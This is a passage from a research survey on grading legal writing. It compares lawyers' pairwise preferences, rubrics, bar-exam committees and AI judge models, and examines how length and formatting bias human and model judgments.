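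Each pair of levels in a task received 17 comparisons on average. If each of 17 lawyers independently has a 66.9% chance of choosing the better draft, a majority will choose it about 93% of the time. The pooled results were close to this, with "good" ranking above "intermediate" in 93% of tasks, "excellent" above "good" in 83%, and "excellent" above "intermediate" in 97%.

In the talk, Yang pointed out that lawyers who were right only 51% of the time would produce a correlation close to 1 if there were enough of them. It would take nearly 7,000 independent judgements per pair for the majority to be right 95% of the time. The correlation therefore measures how well a large group ranks the drafts. The win rate is a better guide to how informative a single choice is, which matters for training because each choice usually becomes one example.

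Pooling the lawyers' judgments can't remove a preference they share, such as one for longer drafts. In *JudgmentBench*, two lawyers who judged the same pair of levels in a task, usually from different drafts, favoured the same level 55.3% of the time. If each had independently chosen the higher level 66.9% of the time, they would have agreed 55.7% of the time. So the lawyers showed no agreement beyond a general tendency to favour the higher level, and that tendency could be a preference for length.

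### Why rubric scores barely changed

The low correlation for rubrics may be due as much to the drafts as to the rubrics. Harvey's criteria often require specific content, such as particular phrases from a transcript. A model told to be "intermediate" still has the same documents and knowledge of law, so it may find most of the same points and explain them more briefly. If so, similar scores would be correct.

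The scores on individual criteria fit this explanation. On the same positive criterion, "excellent" and "intermediate" drafts scored the same 75.4% of the time. The "excellent" draft scored higher in 14.1% of cases and lower in 10.5%. The "excellent" drafts didn't contain many more of the missing points. The ties weren't due to every draft already scoring close to the maximum, since the lawyers' scores were spread across the whole range.

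GPT-5.4's scores show a related pattern. From "intermediate" to "excellent", the average points it awarded rose from 9.4 to 10.3, but the points it deducted for faults rose from 1.9 to 3.0, so the total fell slightly. Removing deductions hardly improved the order of the lawyers' scores, so deductions explain much less of the lawyers' result.

The rubrics may also be to blame. A rubric with two criteria can't reliably rank three drafts, and lawyers who scored the same draft agreed only moderately, with a reliability of 0.442. The rubrics did better on litigation, where the correlation was 0.429, than on transactions, where it was −0.094. Judging by Harvey's explanations of 84 criteria from five of the rubrics, about 80% of the criteria concern one of the six dimensions in the prompt, mostly completeness. The rubrics were therefore relevant to what the prompt varied, though far fewer criteria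 covered qualities such as nuance.

### Reversing the lengths

In the original comparisons, the draft intended to be better was longer 99.3% of the time. "Excellent" drafts were typically about twice as long as "intermediate" ones. A lawyer who always chose the longer draft would have scored almost perfectly, so the original data can't show whether the lawyers recognised quality or responded to length.

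For the follow-up, Yang and colleagues kept each "excellent" draft and replaced the weaker one it had been compared with. The same model wrote the new draft at the same quality setting, with a target length of

$$T=2w_E-w_B$$

where $w_E$ is the number of words in the "excellent" draft and $w_B$ the number in the original weaker draft. If the "excellent" draft had 1,200 words and the weaker one 800, the target was 1,600. The weaker draft was 400 words shorter before and would now be 400 words longer. The researchers accepted the first complete draft that was within 5% of the target and longer than the "excellent" one.

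Twelve of the original lawyers returned and made 300 choices, each corresponding to a pair they had judged before. The table shows how often they preferred the "excellent" draft.

| "Excellent" compared with | Choices | Originally | After the reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Intermediate" | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| "Good" | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| Both | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

The overall fall was 26.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 11.3 to 41.1.

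A simple model can divide the original preference into two parts. Let $l$ be the part associated with length and $q$ everything else that favours the "excellent" draft. Suppose the reversal changes only the direction of the length effect:

$$p_{\text{before}}=0.5+q+l,\qquad p_{\text{after}}=0.5+q-l$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves $2l$, so $l$ is half the fall in the win rate, or 13.3 points. Adding them gives $1+2q$, so $q$ is the average of the two win rates minus 50%, or 7.0 points. The share of the original advantage associated with length is then

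$$\frac{l}{q+l}=\frac{13.3}{7.0+13.3}\approx 66\%$$

The share was similar whether the other draft was "intermediate" (65%) or "good" (68%). The model predicts that lawyers would choose the "excellent" draft 57% of the time if the two drafts were equally long.

These estimates are imprecise because only twelve lawyers took part. The confidence interval for the length share runs from about 44% to 94%, and the one for $q$ from 0.7 to 13.2 points. The choice of scale matters much less, since the same calculation with Bradley–Terry rewards instead of percentages gives a length share of 65%.

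The assumption that only length changed is a bigger problem. The model wrote a new draft instead of padding the old one, and a request for two or three times as many words may well have led it to include more analysis. If the improvement in the new drafts took 10 points from the "excellent" ones, the true length effect would be 8.3 points and its share 41%. If stretching the drafts made them worse by the same amount, the share would be 90%. Every new draft was longer than the one it was compared with, so the results don't separate the effect of rewriting from the effect of length.

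### More analysis or a shortcut?

Lawyers may have had good reasons to prefer longer drafts. Completeness was one of the six dimensions, and a draft that covers more issues is usually longer.

In the original experiment, the lawyers chose the longer draft only about two-thirds of the time, so they weren't choosing mechanically by length. They favoured the draft intended to be better in 70.8% of comparisons in the slower half of the evaluations and 64.9% in the faster half. That draft was almost always the longer one, so if hurried lawyers had relied on length much more than careful ones, the faster half should have had the higher figure.

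Other results make it more plausible that the lawyers used a shortcut. The longer drafts did not meet noticeably more of Harvey's criteria, as they should have if the extra words had mostly added necessary content. The size of the length difference also had little effect. The higher level won 64.0% of comparisons when the drafts differed by up to about 340 words and 65.7% when they differed by more than about 960. Yang and colleagues suggest that the lawyers may have responded more to which draft was longer than to how much longer it was. A general impression that one draft was more thorough would have that effect.

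The lawyers may have relied on such an impression because they spent little time reading. The median comparison took 1.92 minutes, enough to read about 460 words at an ordinary speed, but the median difference in length between the drafts was about 600 words. Each lawyer compared three drafts in pairs, so later comparisons needed less new reading, but many lawyers probably still skimmed.

Both explanations are probably partly true, but the experiment doesn't measure how much each contributes. It also doesn't show that the lawyers were wrong when they chose a long "intermediate" draft over a shorter "excellent" one, because those labels come from a prompt and no one checked the legal quality of each draft. The most senior lawyers, those with at least 20 years' experience, were the least likely to follow the intended order. They chose the higher level in 55.7% of comparisons, compared with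 74.3% for those with four to seven years. The senior lawyers may have cared less about length, or their standards for an excellent draft may have differed from those in the prompt. There were only seven of them, so the difference could also reflect a few individuals.

A better test would lengthen the same draft in two ways, once by repeating its points and once by adding correct points that matter to the client. Lawyers would be judging quality by length if they liked both versions equally, and by substance if they preferred only the version with new points.

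The reversal also weakens the case for using comparisons instead of rubrics. With length balanced, the estimated win rate for comparisons is 57.0%, not far above the 54.2% for rubric scores in the main experiment. These figures come from different sets of lawyers and drafts, so the gap between them is only a rough guide. Yang and colleagues didn't repeat the rubric scoring with the lengths reversed. Rubric scores might also fall, since a longer draft has more chances to meet a criterion, or they might hold up because each criterion requires something specific.

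### Lawyers' comparisons as training data

Yang and colleagues didn't train a model on the lawyers' choices. They leave open whether comparisons or rubrics would make a better reward for legal work, and others could use their data to help test this. The talk listed controlling for surface differences as future work. Yang also said in the talk that the findings were relevant to how law firms should approach post-training, but the length test makes that advice harder to apply.

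In the original pairs, the longer draft was nearly always the one intended to be better. A reward model trained only on the original choices could therefore predict them about as well as the data allow while rewarding little except length.

Adding the comparisons with reversed lengths would help the reward model separate length from quality, but it wouldn't remove the reward for length. In Bradley–Terry terms, being longer adds about 0.56 to a draft's score, and being the "excellent" draft adds about 0.30. That is close to the ratio in case (a) of the invented example, where the reward counted polish twice as much as soundness. Suppose half of a model's drafts are longer, half are better, length and quality are unrelated, and $\beta$ is again 0.5. Under the exponential formula, training would raise the share of better drafts to 65% and the share of longer ones to 75%. With the starting mix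 of case (c), the gain in better drafts would disappear.

A developer could instead show lawyers drafts of equal length, much as the Olmo 3 team dropped chat pairs with too large a difference in length, so that the lawyers would have to choose on some other basis. But each choice would be less informative, so more comparisons would be needed. With a win rate of 57%, it takes about 135 independent comparisons for the majority to favour the better draft 95% of the time, compared with about 21 at the original 66.9%. The extra comparisons would be expensive. Yang and colleagues value the roughly 242 hours lawyers spent on the main experiment at $242,000, assuming a rate of $1,000 an hour.

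Making the drafts equal in length would also prevent a reward model from learning when a client needs a longer answer. To keep that information, a developer could ask lawyers to mark the errors and missing issues in each draft as well as choose one. This would take more time, but it would help the developer tell whether lawyers preferred a draft for its warning about actual notice or for its extra paragraph.

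*LegalBench2* (Guha, 2026) describes a new benchmark in which several lawyers rank responses through pairwise choices. One planned use is to build and validate judge models, then include them in post-training. Guha argues that experts can reasonably disagree about which legal answer is better, which is a good reason to collect several lawyers' choices. But a judge model that perfectly reproduced the original choices in *JudgmentBench* would also reproduce any preference for length in them, so the validation should include pairs in which the weaker answer is longer.

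## Examinations that mark language and legal substance separately

The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* gave one verdict on each pair of drafts, so Yang and colleagues had to work out afterwards how much length had influenced the verdicts. A Polish committee instead assessed judgments written by three models, giving one mark for language and others for legal content. Japanese experts gave each answer a single mark, but many also left comments in which they separated faults of format from faults in applying the law.

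### Three models sit a Polish examination

Poland's National Appeal Chamber decides disputes about public contracts. Lawyers who want to join it take a multiple-choice test, then have two hours to write a judgment on a set of facts. For *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave the exam, after the human candidates had finished, to GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a Polish open model with 11 billion parameters. The official committee marked the results.

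Unlike the candidates, the models could look things up. The researchers built a collection of past decisions, official summaries and commentary on the procurement act, and made it searchable by both keyword and similarity of meaning. The model extracted dates, fees and parties from the facts, and a program used them to write the procedural part from fixed sentences. The model also listed the appellant's allegations, turned each into a research question and drafted a decision on it, and nobody corrected the output.

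The committee could give 90 points for substance and 10 for language. A pass required 50 points and no fundamental error.

| Criterion | Maximum | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 Sonnet | Bielik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction of the judgment | 20 | 18 | 10 | 1 |
| Legal provisions | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Analysis of the facts | 30 | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| Logical flow | 10 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| **All substance** | 90 | 30 | 23 | 5 |
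| Legal terminology | 5 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Vocabulary | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Clarity | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Style | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **All language** | 10 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| **Total** | 100 | 37 | 30 | 8 |

No model earned any points for legal provisions, while GPT-4.1 and Claude earned 70% of the points for language. Their language marks were good but not outstanding because the committee found their legal terminology imprecise.

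Some of the points for substance also reward drafting. "Construction" largely means that the judgment has all its mandatory parts in the right order, which a model could learn from other judgments without understanding the case. The ten points for logical flow seem to correspond to a criterion about the wording of the ruling. Without those two rows, GPT-4.1 scores 5 out of 60, Claude 8 and Bielik 4. GPT-4.1 came first because of its drafting, while Claude did slightly better on law and facts.

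The results on the multiple-choice test were very different. GPT-4.1 answered 74% of the questions correctly and Bielik 70%. Claude ran out of time after 30 of the 50 questions and got 20 right.

### GPT-4.1's judgment as the examiners read it

In the examination case, a public authority rejected a company's bid because one of its documents was incomplete. According to the official solution, the authority should have asked the company for the missing material, so the appeal should succeed.

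The examiners found the ruling in GPT-4.1's judgment correctly constructed and signed, and Karp and colleagues report that the text at first looked to the committee like one of the chamber's own. The judges concluded that "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully". The judgment named a panel of several members in a case that called for one. It confused the content of the bid with the documents supporting it, and so discussed a problem that the facts didn't raise. It supported this discussion with excerpts from earlier rulings that had little to do with the case, and it mishandled the costs.

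The search system may explain some of the zeros for legal provisions. Karp and colleagues acknowledge that it could return provisions from unrelated statutes with similar wording, which the models then cited. All three judgments also got the composition of the panel wrong, which suggests a fault in the shared set-up. Legal restrictions ruled out blind marking, so the committee knew that models had written the texts. Its members said the judgments were so much worse than the candidates' that this knowledge made no difference.

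### The judge model's marks

Karp and colleagues also had GPT-4o mark the three judgments, using the committee's criteria and the official solution.

| Model | Substance, committee | Substance, GPT-4o | Language, committee | Language, GPT-4o | Total, committee | Total, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 30 | 80 | 7 | 8 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 23 | 82 | 7 | 8 | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik | 5 | 77 | 3 | 8 | 8 | 85 |

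GPT-4o gave the two larger models almost the same language marks as the committee did, but its marks for substance were 50 to 72 points higher than the committee's. For legal provisions, it gave each judgment 28 points out of 30, where the committee gave none. It also scored Bielik's judgment within five points of the best one, although the committee considered Bielik's little more than an outline.

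In Bielik's case, GPT-4o did notice an error at the centre of the dispute. It wrote that the judgment relied on the paragraph that forbids supplementing documents and should have considered the one that allows it. It called this a "minor discrepancy" and took off two points. GPT-4o had the official solution, but it still had to decide how much each error mattered. A rubric that weighted that point heavily might have prevented the mistake. Three judgments marked by one older model are too few to show how judge models behave in general, and tests on controlled pairs are better suited to that.

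### Format and application in the Japanese bar examination

Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, gave 21 essay questions to GPT-4o, OpenAI's reasoning model o3, and Claude 3 Opus. In one question in their dataset, a trader agrees to buy five kilograms of matsutake mushrooms for 500,000 yen, to be paid on delivery at the seller's warehouse. The examinee must say whether the seller can claim the price and give reasons.

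Each model answered every question three times. The first prompt had only the question, the second added sample questions with answers from other years, and the third also added the relevant statutes. Seven law faculty members, one per subject, marked the 189 answers out of 100. The average mark was 25.6, barely above the level at which a real candidate fails automatically.

The experts commented on 104 of the answers. The table gives the share of commented answers with each complaint.

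| Complaint | Question only | With examples | With examples and statutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable format, such as fragments in bullet points | 10 of 36 (27.8%) | 2 of 32 (6.3%) | 2 of 36 (5.6%) |
| Weak application to the facts | 13 of 36 (36.1%) | 10 of 32 (31.3%) | 10 of 36 (27.8%) |
| Missing or wrong statutes | Not reported | 11 of 32 (34%) | 6 of 36 (17%) |

Prompting corrected the faults whose remedy could be written into the prompt. Sample answers removed most of the complaints about format, because they show the format directly and the same format suits every question. Supplying the statutes halved the complaints about missing or wrong ones. Complaints about application fell only slightly. A sample answer can show where the application belongs, but the model still has to work out what these particular facts mean for the mushroom seller.

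This fits the earlier finding that 100 training examples correct style, while reasoning needs many more. But the numbers are small. If the comments were independent, a rough 95% confidence interval for the effect of examples on complaints about application would run from a fall of 27 points to a rise of 18, so these complaints could have fallen as much as those about format. The comments were also optional, so an expert with no bullet points to complain about might have commented on the application instead.

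The marks give a mixed picture of how much better format was worth.

| Model | Question only | With examples | With examples and statutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 29.8 | 29.4 | 30.5 |
| GPT-4o | 16.2 | 16.8 | 17.6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 22.3 | 30.4 | 37.1 |

Examples barely changed the marks of o3 and GPT-4o but raised Claude's by eight points. Choi and colleagues don't break down the complaints by model, so Claude may have started with the worst format, or it may have learned more than format from the examples.

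A single mark can also hide how many of an answer's legal references are false. A law graduate checked every statute and precedent cited in the answers and found that 14.8% of the references to statutes and 66.9% of those to precedents were false. About 30% of o3's references were false, compared with about 11% for each of the other two models, yet o3's average mark was the same as Claude's.

Only one expert marked each subject, and law examiners often disagree. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of how people and models grade legal answers, cites a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors marked the same essays. A single professor's marks had a reliability of 0.58, compared with 0.96 for the average of all 17. Choi and colleagues warn against comparing their marks with those of real candidates.

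### How a good impression can spread

Separate marks limit how many points good writing can earn. Under the Polish scheme, a beautifully written judgment with no legal merit gets 10 points out of 100. A single overall mark doesn't show how much the writing contributed. Nagl cites studies in which law grades rose with length, legible handwriting and legal jargon.

The limit works only if examiners can judge language and legal substance separately. Under the halo effect, which the psychologist Edward Thorndike described in 1920, a good impression on one criterion raises the marks on others. Hosking and colleagues found a similar effect among crowdworkers, who marked off-topic answers as less factual.

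Suppose, for illustration, that an examiner uses the Polish weights but the language of an answer determines 30% of every mark for substance. If the answer deserves a share $s$ of the substance points and a share $l$ of the language points, its total is

$$90\,(0.7s+0.3l)+10l=63s+37l$$

Language officially counts for 10 of the 100 points but actually counts for 37. A well-written answer that deserves 40% for substance and 90% for language should fail with 45 points, but it passes with 58.5. A clumsy answer that deserves 60% for substance and 20% for language should pass with 56, but it fails with 45.2. Training a model on these marks would reward better prose more than the official weighting does.

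The Polish committee's marks don't fit a halo effect of that size. GPT-4.1 scored 7 out of 10 for language, so such an effect would have given it about 6 points for legal provisions even if all its law was wrong, but it received none. If anything, legal substance influenced the language marks. In its remarks on language, the committee criticised GPT-4.1 for reasoning that was hard to follow and Bielik for offering almost no legal argument. Those are partly faults of substance, so the language marks may understate how well the models wrote.

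Good lawyers often write well, so marks for language and legal substance can rise together without a halo. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) therefore defines halo as the correlation between a marker's scores beyond what real ability explains. GPT-4o's marks for the Polish judgments could reflect a halo from their fluent language, or just leniency. It gave all three judgments nearly the same marks, so there is too little variation to tell.

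One precaution is to judge a single criterion at a time. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) makes this the main method for its judge models, citing research on halo effects in human ratings. An examination board could go further and have different people mark law and language, though the person marking the law would still read the polished text.

Some criteria cannot be separated. A candidate who writes that an offer "lapsed" when the seller withdrew it has chosen the wrong word and also stated the wrong legal event. In Germany, some marking schemes reserve a share of the points for structure, legal style and language, with one proposal suggesting 15 to 25%. Nagl prefers to credit method and form within each step of the legal analysis, so that every point relates to something an examiner can check. That may well be fairer to students, but separate marks for language and form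 make it easier to see whether a model writes better than it reasons.

### Marks for newer models

Later versions have replaced all the models in the Polish and Japanese studies. In early 2026, examiners in Thailand marked answers from some of these newer versions (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026, *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*). Eight models and 42 people preparing for the bar answered three new questions on civil and commercial law. The models were told to write like a student, and the examiners didn't know that any of the answers came from a model.

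| Examinee | Partnership liability | Directors' authority | Shareholder resolution | Total out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 6 | 7 | 7 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9 | 6 | 5 | 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 2 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| Other five models, range | 0–4 | 3–7 | 1–6 | 8–12 |
| Human average | 3.9 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 12.0 |

These three models reached the usual pass mark of 15, and the two best were one point behind the top human. However, serious legal errors remained. The partnership question required examinees to separate the rules that bind partners among themselves from those on liability to outsiders. Five of the eight models scored 2 or less on it, and the human examinees also found it hard.

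The Thai marks can't show whether current models still write better than they reason, because the scale has no mark for language. It combines the result with the quality of the reasoning. A right result with unusable reasoning, such as a bare "yes, there is a contract" in the contract example, earns at most 1 point out of 10, while a wrong result with good reasoning earns 2 to 4.

Even this division depends on the examiner. All three examiners marked a sample of 15 answers. Three of those answers reached the right result without citing the section that decided the case. One examiner gave them 1, 1 and 2, while the other two gave them between 6 and 8. Akarajaradwong and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the regulation, which doesn't specify how serious such an omission is. Separate marks for law and language would have the same problem wherever the marking scheme doesn't define the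 standard for good legal reasoning.

None of the three studies compared the same model before and after preference training, so the gap between the language and law marks in the Polish examination can't be attributed to that training. Pretraining could also explain the gap if the data included enough court decisions to teach a model the style of a judgment but too little Polish procurement law for it to decide the case.

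## Whether automatic judges can tell sound legal work from polished work

GPT-4o gave high marks to the three Polish judgments that the examiners failed. *LEGALREWARDBENCH* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a newer and much larger benchmark, tested how often 38 judge models picked the better answer in 1,331 pairs of answers to legal questions in Chinese.

### How LegalRewardBench built its pairs

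The questions cover 41 kinds of task at five levels: knowledge (such as reciting a statute), understanding, analysis, decision (such as predicting a criminal sentence) and drafting. About 30 models wrote answers. Annotators with legal knowledge used a reference answer to write a rubric for each question, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored most of the answers against these rubrics. Fixed rules scored statute recitation and sentence prediction, which make up 182 of the pairs.

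The researchers then paired answers with clearly different scores and had law students compare them. They kept a pair only if the student agreed with the automatic preference.

A judge model that relied on layout would get one pair wrong, about a company that hasn't paid a fine of 70,000 yuan. The rejected answer gives the authority's options in a numbered list, but describes the daily surcharge for late payment only as a "specified proportion" of the fine. The preferred answer is in plain sentences and states that the surcharge is 3% a day and can't exceed the original fine.

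### The scores, and what may explain them

Claude Opus 4.7 did best, picking the preferred answer in 86.85% of pairs, where guessing would score 50%. The best specialised reward model, Qwen3-Nemotron-8B-BRRM, scored 78.25%. The table also gives scores for Opus with the reference answer in its prompt and for Qwen3-1.7B, a small general model. It also shows how much longer the preferred answers were on average.

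| Level | Pairs | Preferred answers longer by | Opus 4.7 | Opus with reference | Best reward model | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 306 | 3% | 91.83 | 94.93 | 78.43 | 63.24 |
| Understanding | 228 | 18% | 81.36 | 90.13 | 73.46 | 61.40 |
| Analysis | 377 | 48% | 87.00 | 88.99 | 83.16 | 71.22 |
| Decision | 296 | 88% | 87.50 | 96.11 | 76.52 | 74.49 |
| Drafting | 124 | 14% | 82.66 | 85.48 | 75.81 | 62.90 |
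| All | 1,331 | 33% | 86.85 | 91.81 | 78.25 | 67.66 |

Drafting is the level closest to a lawyer's written work. GPT-5.5 scored 81.85% on it, about the same as Opus. LegalOne-8B, a model built for legal tasks, scored 54.84%. With 124 pairs, the margin of error for Opus is about 7 points either way.

Huang and colleagues conclude that strong general models make more reliable legal judges than specialised reward models do. Size may explain much of the difference. The best two specialised models have 8 billion parameters each, and both scored higher than a general model of the same size, Qwen3-8B (75.69%). Specialised training may therefore well help, but not enough to make up for a much smaller size.

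Giving the judge the reference answer raised Opus's score to 91.81% and Qwen3-8B's to 82.26%, while training Qwen3-8B on 39,000 legal preference pairs brought it to 78.96% at best. This fits the medical experiments, where much of a rubric's benefit came from showing the judge what a correct answer contains. But the annotators had used the same reference answers to write the rubrics, so the reference also reveals much about how the benchmark's winners were chosen. It helped less with drafting, where it raised Opus's score by under 3 points and lowered those of GPT-4o and Kimi K2.5. Two good pleadings can differ greatly, so a single reference may sometimes mislead.

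Length is a more serious problem. Preferred answers averaged 642.6 in length and rejected ones 482.0, so a rule that always picks the longer answer might score well. The averages alone can't show how well, because a few very long answers could account for much of the gap.

Qwen3-1.7B did best on decision tasks and next best on analysis, the two levels where the paired answers differed most in length. On decision tasks it beat GPT-5.5, which scored 72.97%. Such a small model probably doesn't know more about sentencing, so it may have been judging by length or something that goes with it. Opus, by contrast, did best on knowledge, where the two answers were almost equally long. The levels differ in other ways too, but length probably explains less of the score for strong judges than for weak ones.

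Some evidence also suggests that the benchmark measures a useful ability. The researchers had ten of the models each choose the best of four answers that Qwen3-4B had written to questions from two existing legal benchmarks. The models that ranked higher on LegalRewardBench almost always chose better answers (a rank correlation of 0.98). When Claude Opus 4.5 chose, the average score rose from 51.0 to 54.3. The test used only 50 questions from each benchmark, and longer answers might have scored better on those benchmarks too.

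### The pairs that the filter removed

Keeping only the pairs on which the student and the automatic scorer agreed makes the labels more reliable but the test easier. Suppose Gemini picks the sound answer in 85% of pairs and the student in 90%, and their errors are independent. They agree on 78% of the pairs, and 98% of those have the right label. But the filter also removes nine-tenths of the pairs Gemini got wrong. A judge that made exactly the same errors as Gemini would score 100% on the remaining pairs.

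The benchmark excludes any pair in which polish misled the automatic scorer but not the student. Any pair in which it misled both remains, with the wrong label. For drafting tasks, the students also saw the scorer's reasons, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

The filter removed most of the misleading pairs, which may help explain why explicit reasoning made so little difference. Turning on Opus's reasoning mode raised its score by 0.67 points, or about nine pairs, and Qwen3-8B scored 0.91 points lower with reasoning. Huang and colleagues suggest that reasoning keeps a judge from being misled by surface fluency. That may be true, but the benchmark has too few misleading pairs left to test it well. The prompt also asked for a short explanation before the verdict even with the reasoning mode off, which may also have reduced the difference.

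High scores are also limited evidence that a model can assess legal reasoning. Most questions asked for an analysis followed by a final output, and the students were told to compare the analyses only if the final outputs were close in quality.

### Same content, different form

A cleaner design keeps an answer's content constant and changes only its form, so any consistent preference must come from the form. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) did this with 50 general questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the same content twice, once in plain prose and once in markdown, a simple notation for headings, lists and bold text. Five judge models compared each pair in both orders and could declare a tie.

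Four of the judges strongly preferred markdown. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it 76 percentage points more often than plain prose, Gemini 2.5 Flash 72 points, Claude Sonnet 4 68 points and Llama 3.3 40 points. For GPT-4o, the difference was only 10 points.

To check whether markdown is simply easier to read, Soumik and a volunteer judged 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time, while on the same pairs GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time and the other four models chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The human figure is rough because it comes from 60 verdicts, half of them by someone who knew the hypothesis. The two annotators agreed on only 53% of the pairs, which suggests that people have no strong shared preference when the content is the same.

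The models' preference for markdown depended on the subject. Claude Sonnet 4 chose markdown in every comparison on factual and mathematical questions, but had no overall preference in creative writing. The test didn't include legal questions, which seem closer to factual questions than to creative writing.

Soumik also tested padding and completeness separately, which the length reversal with practising lawyers couldn't do. In one set of pairs, the longer answer was meant to add words but no new facts. Llama 3.3 and both Gemini models tended to prefer it, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter answer. In another set, the shorter answer was a full answer cut to about 40% of its length. All five models chose the complete version at least 88% of the time. So a judge model can recognise missing content and still favour padded answers.

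*Style Wins, Substance Loses* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to science. Its benchmark, SciStyleBench, starts with 600 research ideas from conference papers. DeepSeek-V3 rewrote each idea in several styles, including wordy, visionary and overconfident ones. Human reviewers checked a sample of the rewrites and found that about 93% kept the original substance. Judge models then scored every version on novelty, feasibility, significance, rigour and clarity.

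The researchers measured style bias as the average absolute difference between a judge's scores for a restyled idea and for a neutral paraphrase. Four general models averaged 0.57 points. Clarity scores changed the most, by 1.19 points, which is reasonable because style can make an idea clearer. Feasibility scores changed by 0.70 points, which is harder to defend because confident wording doesn't make an experiment easier to run. The measure also counts random variation in a judge's scores as bias.

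A low style bias can also be misleading. OpenReviewer, a model trained to review scientific papers, had a style bias of only 0.08 when it was given background literature from the idea's field, but this was because it was insensitive to almost everything. In that setting, it never gave the stronger of two ideas a higher score.

### Same form, different substance

The complementary design keeps the form constant and puts an error in one answer. In the contract example, both answers would have the courteous opening, the timeline and the four headings, and they would match in length and tone. One would state that a posted acceptance takes effect on posting, so there is a contract, while the other would state that it takes effect on arrival, so there is none. A judge that reliably picked the correct answer would have to be responding to the law. Other pairs could test subtler faults, such as omitting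 a warning about actual notice or citing a real case for a point it doesn't support.

SciStyleBench includes a similar test for research ideas. Besides changing the style, DeepSeek-V3 wrote "flawed" versions with weakened logic, "hollow" versions without substantive support and "enriched" versions with more substance. Given no background literature, Qwen3.5-4B scored the stronger version higher in 86% of pairs, DeepSeek-V3.2 in 76%, Qwen3.5-27B in 51% and Llama 3.1 8B in 2%. Ties count as failures, so a rate below 50% doesn't mean a judge preferred the weaker version.

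Combining the two designs can predict what a judge will do when form and substance conflict. Suppose a judge picks the polished answer 90% of the time when the substance is equal, and the sound answer 80% of the time when the form is equal. In a Bradley–Terry model, polish then adds 2.2 to the log-odds that an answer is picked, and soundness adds 1.4. If the two effects are additive, the judge will choose a sound, plain answer over an unsound, polished one only 31% of the time. If the judge picks the sound answer 95% of the time when the form is equal, that figure rises to 68%. A strong preference for markdown therefore doesn't show by itself that a judge would accept a legal error.

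Ji and colleagues tested such conflicts directly by pairing strong ideas in plain wording with weak ones in persuasive wording, and found that the persuasive wording did not consistently win. Across three settings with different background literature, the four general models scored the strong idea higher 55% of the time on average, but the models differed widely. The average rises to 70% without Llama 3.1 8B, an older model that almost always failed, and Qwen3.5-4B reached 94% with no background literature.

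Soumik's results also suggest that judges with a strong preference for markdown can often identify the better answer when the worse one is superficially appealing. On 200 such pairs from the LLMBar benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 83.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 74%. Telling Claude to work step by step raised its accuracy to 87%, a far larger gain than Opus got from reasoning on LegalRewardBench. The models and prompts differ, but the larger gain is consistent with reasoning helping mainly on misleading pairs.

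Telling the judge models in SciStyleBench to beware of style helped little. Ji and colleagues got better results by training a small model to identify each text's style and pass a warning to the judge. With these warnings, the general models scored the stronger idea higher 76% of the time, up from 50%, although their style bias fell only from 0.57 to 0.50. The small model may have partly learned to recognise DeepSeek's ways of rewriting, so the gain could be smaller on ordinary texts.

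### Checking a legal answer issue by issue

To plant legal errors or notice natural ones, someone has to specify what a sound answer contains, and court judgments can supply this. Lee and colleagues, whose rubrics made a trained model more correct but less thorough, used 24,406 Korean judgments to build LEGIT, a dataset published at the ACL conference in 2026. LEGIT gives the judge model a series of narrow questions in which form shouldn't matter, though it doesn't hold form constant.

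Gemini 2.0 Flash turned each court judgment into a tree. What the claimant wants is at the top, and the issues that decide the claim are below it, each with the parties' arguments and the court's conclusion. The model under test gets the facts and predicts the outcome, with reasons. For each issue, a judge model then checks whether the answer mentions it (coverage) and whether it reaches the court's conclusion (correctness). The right final order earns 5 points. Coverage is worth up to 2 points and correctness up to 3, each divided equally among the issues.

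In a simplified version of the paper's insurance example, a man has died and the beneficiaries claim on his accident policy. The death counts as an insured accident only if it was sudden, fortuitous and external. The court finds that it was sudden and fortuitous but not external, because an existing illness caused it, and dismisses the claim. There are four issues (the three conditions and whether the death was an insured accident), so each is worth 0.5 points for coverage and 0.75 for correctness.

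| Invented answer | Order | Coverage | Correctness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismisses the claim because this was no insured accident, without discussing the conditions | 5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 6.25 |
| Discusses every issue, finds all three conditions met and orders payment | 0 | 2 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Discusses every issue and dismisses the claim because the death was external but not sudden | 5 | 2 | 1.5 | 8.5 |
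| Follows the court on every issue | 5 | 2 | 3 | 10 |

The third answer gets two of the three conditions wrong and still scores 8.5, because it reaches the right result for the wrong reason. The problem is clear from the separate score for correctness but hard to see in the total. A developer who wanted sound reasoning would have to look at the component scores or give the final order less weight.

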